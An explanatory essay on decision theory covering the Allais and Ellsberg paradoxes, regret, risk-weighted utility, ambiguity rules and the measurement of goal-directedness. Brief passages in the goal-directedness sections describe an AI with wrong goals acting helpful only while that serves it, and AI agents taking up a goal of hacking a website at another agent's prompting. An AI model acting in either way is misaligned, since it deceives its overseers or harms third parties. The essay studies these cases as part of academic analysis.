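People choose between Certain and Nearly certain, and then between 34 in 100 and 33 in 100. Many take Certain and 33 in 100, for reasons that sound sensible. In the first choice they could have $2,400 for sure, so an extra $100 isn't worth even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second they will probably get nothing anyway, so one more losing ticket hardly matters.

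If someone maximises expected utility and prefers Certain to Nearly certain, then

*u*($2,400) > 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.66*u*($2,400) + 0.01*u*($0).

Subtracting 0.66*u*($2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34*u*($2,400) > 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0).

If she also prefers 33 in 100 to 34 in 100, then

0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.67*u*($0) > 0.34*u*($2,400) + 0.66*u*($0),

and subtracting 0.66*u*($0) from both sides leaves

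0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0) > 0.34*u*($2,400).

This contradicts the inequality from her preference for Certain, so no utility function fits both preferences. She has broken the independence axiom, which requires her to ignore tickets 35 to 100 because they pay the same whichever option she picks.

Kahneman and Tversky used these choices in their 1979 paper introducing prospect theory, a rival account of how people choose. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put most of that paper's questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with prizes in current local money. A little under half of participants made the Allais choices, and the effect appeared in every country. *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior* (2015) reports that 49% of 1,199 Japanese twins chose this way on a version of the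 problem, while only 6% made the opposite pair of choices. Simple carelessness doesn't explain these figures, because the formula that Lichtenstein and Slovic used to test for random errors gives an impossible negative value here.

Random error is a more serious worry for a related pattern, the common ratio effect. Kahneman and Tversky found that 80% of people preferred a guaranteed prize of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When they divided both chances by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Expected utility theory implies that nobody's preference should change. But dividing the chances brings the two expected utilities closer together, so people who make random errors will make more of them. Christina McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that this alone could produce the effect. When they asked people to value the gambles rather than choose between them,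 they found no systematic effect.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation method has biases of its own. They count only experiments in which the majority switches, because even someone who makes errors should choose the option she prefers at least half the time. By that test, 41% of 143 earlier experimental designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show its opposite. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, the figure is 10% for each.

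The majority test works better for one person who chooses many times than for a group, because a group's majority can switch without anyone's preference changing. Suppose that 60 people in 100 slightly prefer the certain prize and choose it 90% of the time, while the other 40 strongly prefer the gamble and always take it. Then 54 people choose the certain prize. If the 60 make more errors after the cut and choose the safer option only 63% of the time, about 38 people choose it, which is no longer a majority.

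The effect also depends on which prizes researchers pick. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated an agent that follows prospect theory, it reversed its preference in only 383 of 3,645 pairs of choices. In all of these, the certain prize was within 20% of the gamble's average value. So if we describe each prize only by its size, expected utility theory does rule out these reversals, and many people make them, at least when the options are close in value.

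### Pricing regret

The contradiction depends on treating $0 as the same consequence in both choices. Someone who takes Nearly certain and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain $2,400. She may feel much worse than someone who gets nothing from a gamble she was unlikely to win. If so, "nothing" and "nothing, after refusing a certain $2,400" are different consequences with different utilities, and the contradiction disappears.

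We can work out how bad the regret has to be if she values money in proportion to its amount, at one point per $100. Then 33 in 100 scores 8.25 and 34 in 100 scores 8.16, so she prefers 33 in 100. Certain scores 24, and Nearly certain scores 24.09 plus 1% of the utility of getting nothing after refusing a certain prize. She therefore prefers Certain only if that consequence scores below −9, which makes it worse for her than losing $900.

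Some theorists have built comparisons like this into the theory itself. In *Counterfactual Desirability* (2017), Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory so that an agent can have preferences about what would have happened if she had chosen differently. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the common ratio choices break independence if a consequence includes only what the person gets, but need not if it also includes what she would have got from the other option.

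A difficulty for this defence is that someone who picks 33 in 100 and draws ticket 1 would also have won $2,400 with the other option. She has missed the same prize as the person who took Nearly certain, so the missed prize alone can't explain why only that person feels terrible. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that winning nothing is worse when the alternative was guaranteed to pay. Alternatively, people who pick 33 in 100 may not expect to find out what they missed. An experimenter could test this by promising to show everyone the winning ticket. If fear of finding out explains the choices, more people should then pick 34 in 100.

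### The last apple

Sometimes a new description is plainly the right one. In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but takes nothing when there is only one. If the consequences are described only as "an apple" and "nothing", she breaks the weak axiom, because she has chosen each when she could have had the other. But her behaviour makes sense, because she would like an apple but doesn't want to be greedy, and taking the last apple is greedier than taking one of two.

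Unfortunately, the same move works for any agent. Take Ben, the customer who switches from soup to salad when the lunch counter runs out of pie. If we give a utility of 1 to "soup when there is pie" and "salad when there is no pie", and 0 to the dishes he turns down on those two menus, Ben maximises utility. In general, we can label every option with the menu it comes from. No two menus then have a consequence in common, so a choice from one can never be inconsistent with a choice from another.

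With this freedom, we can no longer use Ben's utilities to predict his next lunch. If the counter adds a sandwich, everything on the new menu is a new consequence without a utility. Money pumps also no longer show that an agent is irrational. The job candidate who pays $60 to get back her original contract can say that "contract A after three swaps" is a different consequence, and that she likes it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that expected utility theory would then be "effectively vacuous or impotent" as a standard of rationality.

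### Which differences count?

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescription. Under his proposal, we can treat two consequences as different only when something about them could justify preferring one to the other. The guest's choice passes this test, because not wanting to be greedy is a good reason to leave an apple. Ben's choice fails it unless the pie makes some difference to the soup.

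Broome's rule also applies to an example from Tversky and Kahneman, discussed in Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*. A disease threatens 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 of them for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But they would also rather take a one-in-three chance that nobody dies than accept 400 certain deaths. These are the same two options in different words. The preferences would be consistent if "200 people live" and "400 people die" counted as different consequences, but Broome's rule doesn't allow this because there is no good reason to prefer one to the other.

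Under this rule, whether the Allais choices are rational depends on whether it is reasonable to mind losing a prize more because it was certain. The axioms can't determine that. Bermúdez objects that we have to know which preferences are rational before we can apply the rule, which is what we wanted to learn from decision theory.

To apply Broome's rule, we have to judge which differences between outcomes are worth caring about, and neither Savage nor von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed to tell us that. The rule is less circular than it sounds, because we can make those judgements without already knowing how to weigh risks. But since we need them, the axioms can't show that a choice is irrational without a view about what is worth wanting, which many people hoped to do without.

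The rule is also a poor guide to prediction. In another of Bermúdez's examples, a surgeon operating on a murderer feels differently about "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives". To predict what she will do, we need to know which description she has in mind, even if a rational surgeon wouldn't treat the two as different outcomes. Buchak suggests that describing a decision badly may be a different fault from the irrationality that decision theory is about.

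For prediction, it makes more sense to limit redescription by the evidence. We can look for the simplest description that fits all of someone's preferences together. If the guest leaves the apple because she doesn't want to look greedy, we would expect her to leave the last biscuit too, and she might take the apple when nobody is watching. Dietrich and List have proposed a framework for stating such limits, which separates three kinds of property: those of the option itself, such as being sweet; those the option has only in a particular setting, such as being the last one; and those of the setting, such as being a formal dinner. A theorist can then state explicitly which of these an agent may care about.

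Guala has defended simply accepting that any preferences can fit the theory. He treats expected utility theory as a way of organising what we know about someone's beliefs and desires, rather than a test that she could fail. On this view, the Allais choices show that she minds losing a guaranteed prize, and the theory helps us measure how much. By the calculation above, she minds this more than she would mind losing $900.

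But that figure is useful only if it helps predict something else, such as how much she would pay not to learn what she had turned down. If we had to invent a new attitude for every choice, we would only be restating her choices. So someone who uses the theory in Guala's way still needs to limit redescription, though to improve predictions rather than to judge her.

### Changing the formula instead

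Buchak has a different answer to Allais. In a theory she published in 2013, $0 is the same consequence wherever it appears, but people may weigh probabilities in different ways. Each agent has a risk function *r*, which turns the chance of doing at least a certain amount well into a weight. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst prize. We then add each step up to a better prize, multiplied by the weight for the chance of getting at least that prize. With three prizes, from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*₃, the value is

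*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂) · (*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)) + *r*(*p*₃) · (*u*(*x*₃) − *u*(*x*₂)),

where *p*₂ is the chance of getting at least *x*₂ and *p*₃ is the chance of getting *x*₃. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst prize, for instance with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.2.

Suppose that an agent has this risk function and that her utility for money is simply the number of dollars. Nearly certain is then worth

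0.99^1.2 × 2,400 + 0.33^1.2 × 100 = 2,371.23 + 26.44 = 2,397.67.

The table compares the four options.

| Option | Average prize | Value with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $2,400 | 2,400.00 |
| Nearly certain | $2,409 | 2,397.67 |
| 34 in 100 | $816 | 657.64 |
| 33 in 100 | $825 | 660.93 |

She makes the Allais choices even though she feels no regret and values every dollar equally. To her, the chance of an extra $100 on 33 tickets is worth $26.44. Going from 100 winning tickets to 99 lowers the gamble's value by $28.77, so she refuses that trade. Going from 34 to 33 lowers it by only $23.14, so she accepts.

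Buchak's axioms are essentially Savage's, with a weaker principle in place of the sure-thing principle, so the theory still rules out cycles. Its predictions also differ from those of the regret explanation. Researchers could tell people that a coin toss will decide whether they get Certain or Nearly certain, and ask which they hope for. Someone who only fears regretting her own choice, and who values money in proportion to its amount, should hope for Nearly certain, but Buchak's agent should hope for Certain, because she values Nearly certain at only 2,397.67 even when she has no choice to make.

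In 2024 the philosophers Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson objected that Buchak's agent may be indifferent between two options and still not be happy to let a coin decide between them. It seems that she should be, since she likes both options equally. With the risk function above, a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth about $435 to her, so she is indifferent between that gamble and $435 in cash. If a coin toss decides which she gets, she has a 25% chance of $1,000, a 50% chance of $435 and a 25% chance of nothing. By Buchak's formula this is worth only about $415, so she would pay up to about $20 to avoid the coin toss.

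Buchak could reply that her agent cares about the overall spread of possible prizes, and that the coin changes the spread. But it is hard to explain the $20 to someone who will get something she values at $435 whichever way the coin lands. Bottomley and Williamson prefer a theory in which attitudes to risk can vary with the utility at stake. Like Buchak's, it allows the Allais choices, but its agents don't mind the coin.

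### Is a stone an agent?

The model can also be too permissive about what counts as an agent. If an agent is anything that maximises a utility function, and any function will do, then a stone is an agent. A constant function gives every outcome the same number, so the stone maximises it whatever it does. The stone also maximises a function that gives 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that modelling something as the maximiser of a constant function leads to no false predictions only because it leads to no real predictions. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that would also follow a different rule if the rest of the world worked differently. For example, a rat that has learned to press the left lever for food would learn to press the right one if someone swapped the wires,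 whereas a stone would lie still either way.

This condition excludes the stone but, as worded, not much else. A lamp that flickers when its surroundings are damp also changes its rule, and a constant utility function fits the lamp's behaviour because it fits any behaviour. The condition is informative only if the utility function makes some behaviour worse than others.

Jørgensen and colleagues ask when a group counts as a single agent. One of their examples is a common design for learning programs, in which an "actor" picks actions that a "critic" rates highly. The critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but we can predict how they behave together by treating the pair as one agent that does. This is a reason to call the pair an agent, and it would not apply to two parts chosen at random.

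### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict what it does.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely, and moves one way or the other. To test whether the mouse is after the cheese, we give getting the cheese a utility of 1 and missing it −1. We then assume that the mouse chooses each move with a probability proportional to

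exp(*β* × expected utility of the move).

The number *β* represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If *β* is zero, the mouse moves at random, and if *β* is very large, it almost always goes for the cheese. We choose the *β* that best predicts the mouse's actual moves. To calculate the score, we take the logarithm of the probability of each move under that *β*, average these logarithms, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

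Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best *β* predicts exactly that, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because a negative *β* predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could put a minus sign in front of the score when *β* is negative.

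A constant utility function now scores zero, because it predicts random movement whatever *β* is. So does a function that depends only on things the mouse can't affect, such as the weather. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving *β* then gives the same predictions.

Tailor-made utility functions are harder to exclude. If utility can depend on the mouse's own movements, any mouse with completely fixed habits gets the top score for "wanting" to move as it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting researchers define utility over other things, such as who has the cheese. For the same reason, they think we would learn little from scoring a language model's goals over the text it writes. Like Broome's rule, this restriction limits what utility can depend on, but it is based on what the researcher chooses to measure rather than on what is worth caring about.

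One of their experiments shows how easily a narrower goal can fit an agent's behaviour. A simulated agent had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the area, the agent's score for wanting to reach it fell, because more ways of moving would have got there by luck. But the score stayed high when a program searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. The agent always went to the nearest squares in the goal area, so it looked as if it wanted only those.

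### What the score misses

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse searching for cheese in a grid that has none. All its routes are equally good, so we can't tell searching from wandering. In a second example, the grid contains a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes, so its movements can't show whether it wants to get there.

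MacDermott and colleagues can accept both cases, since they describe the score as a measure of the evidence for a goal and say that a lack of evidence doesn't show there is no goal. But someone who wants to know whether an AI system has a dangerous goal may need the answer before the system can pursue it. Tom Everitt and colleagues published a method in 2025 that deals with part of this problem. They test what a language model can do in controlled conditions, then work out the best it could achieve on a task with those abilities and compare this with what the model actually does. If the model falls short of that best, it is less willing, not just less able. The method can't help with abilities the model doesn't yet have.

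Rajcic and Søgaard also object that goals come in endless versions. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues confirms that the score can't always distinguish these goals. If the mouse can affect its hunger only by getting cheese, it must score at least as high for wanting cheese as for wanting to be full. To find out which it wants, we would have to offer it something else to eat.

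The problem is harder with two mice. If the first moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and how the first expects it to respond. Models that include this reasoning quickly become too large to compute. The problem also arises with AI agents. Levine mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of them took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal.

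An alternative is to look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard tried this with up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each trained on one of two tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't store goals in any standard form. But this was a narrow test. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, whose method they criticise, had looked at the activity of running networks, which may show a pattern even if the raw weights don't.

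*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches and gives a reason not to rely on behaviour alone. A capable system with the wrong goals may still act helpfully because being helpful serves those goals for now. A utility function that values being helpful would predict the system's behaviour very well until helping stopped serving its goals.

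MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's surroundings might separate its real goals from those that merely happen to fit its behaviour. Suppose the cheese has always been on the left. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that has learned to go left will have behaved identically, so a utility function that values cheese and one that values going left both predict their moves perfectly. If we put the cheese on the right, at least one of these functions will be wrong about each mouse.

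## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

In Allais's choices everyone knows the exact chances, because there are 100 numbered tickets, but in most decisions people don't. A cook with a box of eggs from an unfamiliar shop may think the chance of a rotten one is between 5% and 20%, with no reason to settle on any figure in that range. The figure matters because her best act changes from using the bowl to using the saucer when the chance reaches one in eight.

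### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with numerical probabilities, from uncertainty, which they can't. He thought people faced uncertainty when they had no relevant statistics, couldn't calculate the odds, or were dealing with an event that was in some way unique. A spin of a roulette wheel is a risk, while the success of a new kind of business is uncertain.

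In Savage's theory, this distinction does not affect a consistent agent's choices. Anyone who satisfies his axioms acts as if she had a probability for every event and uses all these probabilities in the same way. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that these events include Donald Trump's re-election as well as the toss of a fair coin. If she gives his re-election and heads a 50% chance each, she should be indifferent between staking a prize on one or the other, however little she knows about politics. Her ignorance matters only later, because news will change her probability for his re-election more easily than her probability for heads.

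Savage admitted that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and complained that neither his theory nor any other he knew of made this feeling less vague.

### Thirty red balls and sixty others

The economist Daniel Ellsberg looked for choices in which the distinction does matter. In an example from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball at random.

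| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People choose first between the bets on red and black, then between the two bets on a pair of colours. Ellsberg found that they very often chose "red" and then "black or yellow", the bets with known odds of one in three and two in three.

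Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of the three colours. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers "red" to "black" must have *r* > *b*. If she also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. No probabilities satisfy both conditions, whatever the utility of $100. She has broken the sure-thing principle, because a yellow ball pays the same on both bets in each pair.

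Ellsberg tried these questions on prominent economists and statisticians. A few obeyed the axioms. Others, including Savage himself, broke them and wanted to keep their choices even after thinking about the conflict.

Later experiments used a similar problem with two urns, one holding black and white balls in known proportions and the other in unknown proportions. People bet on black and then on white, choosing an urn each time. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) reports that about 60% choose the urn with known proportions for both bets, and cites a review in which the median across studies was 59%. But the size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the point at which people became indifferent between known and unknown odds, and found an aversion to unknown odds "only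 as a secondary phenomenon". Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann note that people sometimes prefer unknown odds, depending on how likely the event is and whether they stand to gain or lose.

The statistician Howard Raiffa thought the common choices were a mistake. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two bets someone gets. One coin gives her "red" on heads and "black or yellow" on tails. Another gives her "black" on heads and "red or yellow" on tails. She prefers the first coin's bet on both heads and tails, so it seems she should prefer that coin. But whatever colour the ball is, each coin gives her a 50% chance of $100. Ellsberg replied that tossing a coin changes the problem. It does, because it replaces unknown odds with known ones, but he still has to explain why someone who prefers both bets on one coin should be indifferent between the coins.

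### Why not pick a number?

Savage's defenders can tell the cook to choose a probability, perhaps the middle of her range. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage’s Axioms?*, answer that choosing a number without evidence can be irrational. They imagine a health official deciding whether to give newborn babies a vaccine that prevents deaths from a virus but may also cause some. Nobody knows the risk of death from the virus or from the vaccine. The official will have to justify the decision to bereaved parents, and could hardly do so with a probability chosen only to satisfy Savage's axioms.

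Treating all the possibilities as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities then depend on how the possibilities are listed. Gilboa and colleagues made up two words, "cydophines" and "abordites". Someone who doesn't know what they mean might put the chance that all cydophines are abordites at one half, since the claim is either true or false. But she could also list four possibilities (cydophines are a kind of abordite, abordites are a kind of cydophine, nothing is both, or the two overlap in some other way) and put the chance at one quarter.

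The official still has to decide, and some probability would have supported whichever decision they make. So refusing to pick a number doesn't make a single decision less arbitrary, but it lets the official admit that the evidence doesn't settle the probability and choose by a method that doesn't assume it does.

### A range for the egg

We can represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of red is 1/3, but the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The set can exclude logically possible values that the agent has reason to rule out. The cook's set runs from 5% to 20% because of evidence such as how other eggs from similar shops have turned out.

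Each act now has a range of expected utilities, and the table gives the two ends of each range.

| Act | If the chance is 5% | If the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 9.5 | 8 |
| Break into saucer | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Throw away | 7.53 | 7.6 |

Throwing the egg away is worse than both alternatives at every probability in the range, so the cook can rule it out. Using the bowl is better at one end of the range, and using the saucer is better at the other. Unlike the charity director, she knows exactly how much she values each consequence. She is unable to rank the two acts only because her beliefs give a range of probabilities rather than a single one.

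**Maximin expected utility.** Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. An agent finds the lowest expected utility that each act could have and picks the act with the highest of these values. The cook compares 8 with 8.6 and uses the saucer. In Ellsberg's urn, the agent makes the common choices, picking "red" over "black" because their lowest chances of winning are 1/3 and 0, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" because theirs are 2/3 and 1/3.

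**The weighted minimum-maximum rule.** An agent can also take account of the highest expected utility. If *w* is the weight she puts on the lowest, an act scores

*w* × lowest + (1 − *w*) × highest.

The bowl scores 9.5 − 1.5*w* and the saucer 8.9 − 0.3*w*. Both score 8.75 when the weights are equal. The cook should use the saucer if she puts more than half the weight on the lowest figure, and the bowl if she puts less. The choices in Ellsberg's urn also switch at half. The rule gives the common choices above that weight and the opposite ones, which he saw less often, below it.

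**Levi's admissibility.** The philosopher Isaac Levi counted an option as admissible if it maximises expected utility for at least one probability in the set. The bowl and the saucer both qualify. Levi let the agent choose between admissible options on other grounds, such as security. If the cook cares about security, she uses the saucer, because only the bowl could leave her with no omelette.

**Bewley's status quo rule.** The economist Truman Bewley held that an agent prefers one act to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Otherwise she sticks with what she was already doing. A cook who normally breaks eggs straight into the bowl carries on, as does one who normally uses a saucer. A cook who normally throws doubtful eggs away should stop, but the rule doesn't determine which of the other acts she should choose instead. Nau (2006), in *The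 Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, extends this idea of unanimity to agents whose utilities are also indefinite.

Levi's and Bewley's rules can give different results for a compromise. Suppose the cook can crack the egg slowly at the edge of the bowl, ready to pull it away. This is a little more trouble than breaking it straight in (utility 9.4 if the egg is good) but saves some of the omelette if the egg is bad (utility 3.4). Its expected utility is 9.1 if the probability of a bad egg is 5%, and 8.2 if it is 20%. Neither the bowl nor the saucer has higher expected utility at both ends of this range, so under Bewley's rule a cook who has always used the compromise keeps using it. Levi's rule excludes it, because at every probability in the range at least one of the other two acts is better.

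### Telling a range from a number

Bets can show whether the cook has a range of probabilities or a single one. Her choice about the omelette can't, because if she follows maximin expected utility, she uses the saucer, just as she would if she were sure that the chance of a rotten egg was 20%. If she must choose between a dollar if the egg is rotten and a dollar if three coin tosses all land heads, which has a 12.5% chance, she bets on the coins, because the lowest chance of a rotten egg in her range is 5%. She then chooses between a dollar if the egg is good and a dollar if the tosses don't all land heads, which has an 87.5% chance. The lowest chance of a good egg is 80%, so she bets on the coins again. No single probability explains both choices, because the chance of a rotten egg would have to be below 12.5% for the first and above 12.5% for the second.

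Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, looked for this kind of pattern in the choices of 154 people. Each person repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, which paid out in different states. They knew the second state had a one-in-three chance, but not how the remaining two thirds were split between the other two. Suppose someone buys more of the second asset than of the first when the first is cheaper, and more of the second than of the third when the third is cheaper. A single set of probabilities could fit these choices only if the first and third states each had a chance below one third, which is impossible because their chances add up to two thirds.

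The researchers measured how closely each person's choices fitted various theories, using extensions of Afriat's efficiency index. Expected utility theory fitted about as well as it did in an otherwise identical experiment where people knew all three chances. With unknown chances, 29% of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility and 68% did for a broad class of theories that allow many probabilities, though a broader class can't fit worse and will usually fit better. For 43% of people, the weighted rule fitted better than any theory that gave the three states equal probabilities, and for 45% it fitted worse. The best-fitting weight on the lowest figure was typically just above one half. This evidence suggests that most people only mildly dislike unknown odds and that no single rule describes everyone.

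### Too much caution

Maximin expected utility uses only the least favourable probability, so the cook uses the saucer even if she finds 20% barely credible. If she knew nothing about the egg, her range would run from 0 to 100%. The lowest expected utilities would then be 0 for the bowl, 7 for the saucer and 7.5 for throwing the egg away, so she would throw away any such egg. If the lower limit of her range is 5%, she throws the egg away once the upper limit reaches about 74%.

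Defenders of the rule reply that a sensible agent doesn't include every conceivable probability. If 20% isn't worth taking seriously, she should leave it out. Her decision then depends heavily on which probabilities she includes, and people who can't settle on a single probability may find it no easier to settle on the lowest and highest ones to consider.

Ellsberg proposed a less extreme rule. He says many people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, without expecting it. His rule averages an act's expected utility on the best estimate with its lowest expected utility, giving the estimate more weight the more confident the agent is in it. Suppose the cook's best estimate is 10%. If *c* is the weight on that estimate, the bowl scores 8 + *c* and the saucer 8.6 + 0.2*c*, so she should use the bowl only if *c* is above three quarters.

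Bewley's rule has a different fault. Under this rule, two cooks with the same eggs, beliefs and tastes should act differently if they have different habits, even though neither has any reason to think her own habit better. Gilboa and colleagues accept that relying on defaults excuses what people usually call status quo bias. They don't think there is always a perfectly rational choice, and they regard both defaults and worst-case rules as compromises.

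### Paying not to know

Free information can't harm someone who maximises expected utility, because she can always ignore it, but it can seem to harm an agent who uses a set of probabilities. Suppose an agent uses maximin expected utility and values money in proportion to its amount. A yellow ball from Ellsberg's urn will win her $100, and she has to name red or black as a second winning colour. If she must choose before the draw, she names black, which gives her a two-thirds chance of winning, worth about $67, whatever the mix of balls in the urn.

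Suppose that someone will draw the ball and tell her whether it is yellow before she chooses. If it isn't yellow, the chance that it is red is between 1/3, if the urn holds 60 black balls, and 1, if it holds none. The chance that it is black is between 0 and 2/3, so she will name red. She can predict that hearing the news would turn her bet on "black or yellow" into a bet on "red or yellow", which is worth only about $33 to her beforehand. She would therefore pay up to $33 not to hear it.

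She is also inconsistent over time, since she plans to name black and then names red. Like the cook who paid a trader not to make an offer, she pays to keep herself from changing her plan later.

The same rule can prevent an agent from learning. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) describes an experiment with two urns. One has 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other has 100 green or yellow balls in unknown proportions. People can bet $10 on white, green or yellow, and they can make the bet depend on two sample balls from the unknown urn. If *g* is the share of green balls, betting on the colour of the first sample wins with probability *g*² + (1 − *g*)², which is never below one half, so this plan beats betting on white whatever the unknown urn contains. But suppose the agent sees a green ball and still thinks the urn might contain only one green ball. The lowest chance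 of winning on green is then 1%, compared with 49% for white, so she bets on white.

She could avoid these losses by sticking to her plan, but Gustafsson's objection to the job candidate who did this applies again, because she would be acting against her preferences at the time. In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restricting the set of probabilities so that the agent's plans and later choices always agree. For the bet on yellow and a second colour, this means combining any chance of yellow in her original range with any later chance of red. The set then includes probabilities under which neither black nor yellow can be drawn, although she knows that 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. She no longer changes her mind, but only because she now prefers "red or yellow" from the start, which means giving up one of the choices the theory was meant to explain.

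Bewley's rule does better here. If the agent treats her plan as the status quo, she sticks with black after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, because red isn't better under every probability, so she has no reason to pay to avoid the news. Thornley's rule works for the charity director in much the same way.

### Judging rules by their results

Most of these objections appeal to principles of consistency. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that we should judge rules by the results of following them. He holds that representation theorems can be used to interpret choices but not to decide what to do. In his view, a policymaker should start with what she wants to achieve and which possibilities the evidence allows, then look for a rule that works reasonably well across all of them.

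Manski favours minimax regret. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option, given how the world really is, and the rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose treatment A would save between 50% and 60% of patients, and treatment B between 40% and 90%. Under maximin, we would choose A, because its worst case is 50% and B's is 40%. But A could save 40 fewer patients in every 100 than B (if A saves 50 and B would have saved 90), whereas B could save at most 20 fewer than A (if B saves 40 and A would have saved 60). Under minimax regret, we would therefore choose B.

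A planner who can divide the patients should do so. By Manski's formula, two thirds should get B, which reduces the maximum loss to about 13 in 100. For the cook, the bowl and the saucer each have a maximum regret of 0.6, so minimax regret ranks them equally. A café that needed many omelettes could use the bowl for half and the saucer for the rest, which would reduce its maximum average regret to 0.3. Manski and two colleagues have also applied minimax regret to climate policy, as an alternative to averaging the forecasts of competing climate models.

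A familiar objection is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose that doctors develop treatment C, which would save between 20% and 95% of patients. The maximum regrets become 45 for A, 55 for B and 70 for C, so a planner who has to give everyone the same treatment switches from B to A. This looks like Ben switching from soup to salad when the pie runs out. Manski could reply that the planner, unlike Ben, has a reason to switch, because C has increased how much she might lose by choosing B. But we can't tell from the results whether to care about the lowest number of survivors or the largest avoidable loss, and in the original choice these lead to different treatments. Manski accepts that when no policy is at least as good as the others in every case, a planner can call her choice reasonable but not optimal.

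### Repair or replacement?

These rules repair the model to the extent that they all keep Savage's acts, states, consequences and utilities, and agree with expected utility theory when the set contains a single probability. They also all use expected utilities, except minimax regret, which can be applied to results without averaging them.

Bewley's rule makes the smallest change. It gives up completeness but keeps the sure-thing principle, because a state in which two acts have the same consequence cancels out of the comparison under every probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists require only that an agent be able to complete her preferences without breaking the other requirements of rationality. Bewley's cook can do that by settling on any probability in her range. Maximin expected utility and the weighted rule make a larger change. They rank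 every act but give up the sure-thing principle, which Savage used to derive probabilities from preferences.

Losing that principle also makes it harder to infer beliefs from bets. Suppose one person thinks Ellsberg's urn has between 15 and 45 black balls and considers only the lowest expected utility. Another thinks it could have anywhere from none to 60, and puts three quarters of the weight on the lowest expected utility and a quarter on the highest. Both value a bet on "black" as if it had a one-in-six chance of winning and a bet on "red or yellow" as if it had an even chance, and they agree about every other bet on the colours. A revealed preference theorist can treat them as the same. A mentalist will say that the first has firmer beliefs and the second is less cautious, and will need evidence besides these bets to tell them apart.

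The change is even larger for someone who uses the model as a standard. In Savage's theory, beliefs and desires determine which acts are best. When the probabilities are unknown, the cook also needs an attitude to unknown odds, a way of choosing between admissible acts, or a habit to fall back on, and the axioms don't supply any of these. She still needs a complete list of states, which Manski describes as a list of "known unknowns", so it leaves out anything she hasn't thought of.

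## Choosing when some consequences have not been thought of

An agent's list of states and consequences is often incomplete, sometimes because she simplified it on purpose and sometimes because a possibility never occurred to her.

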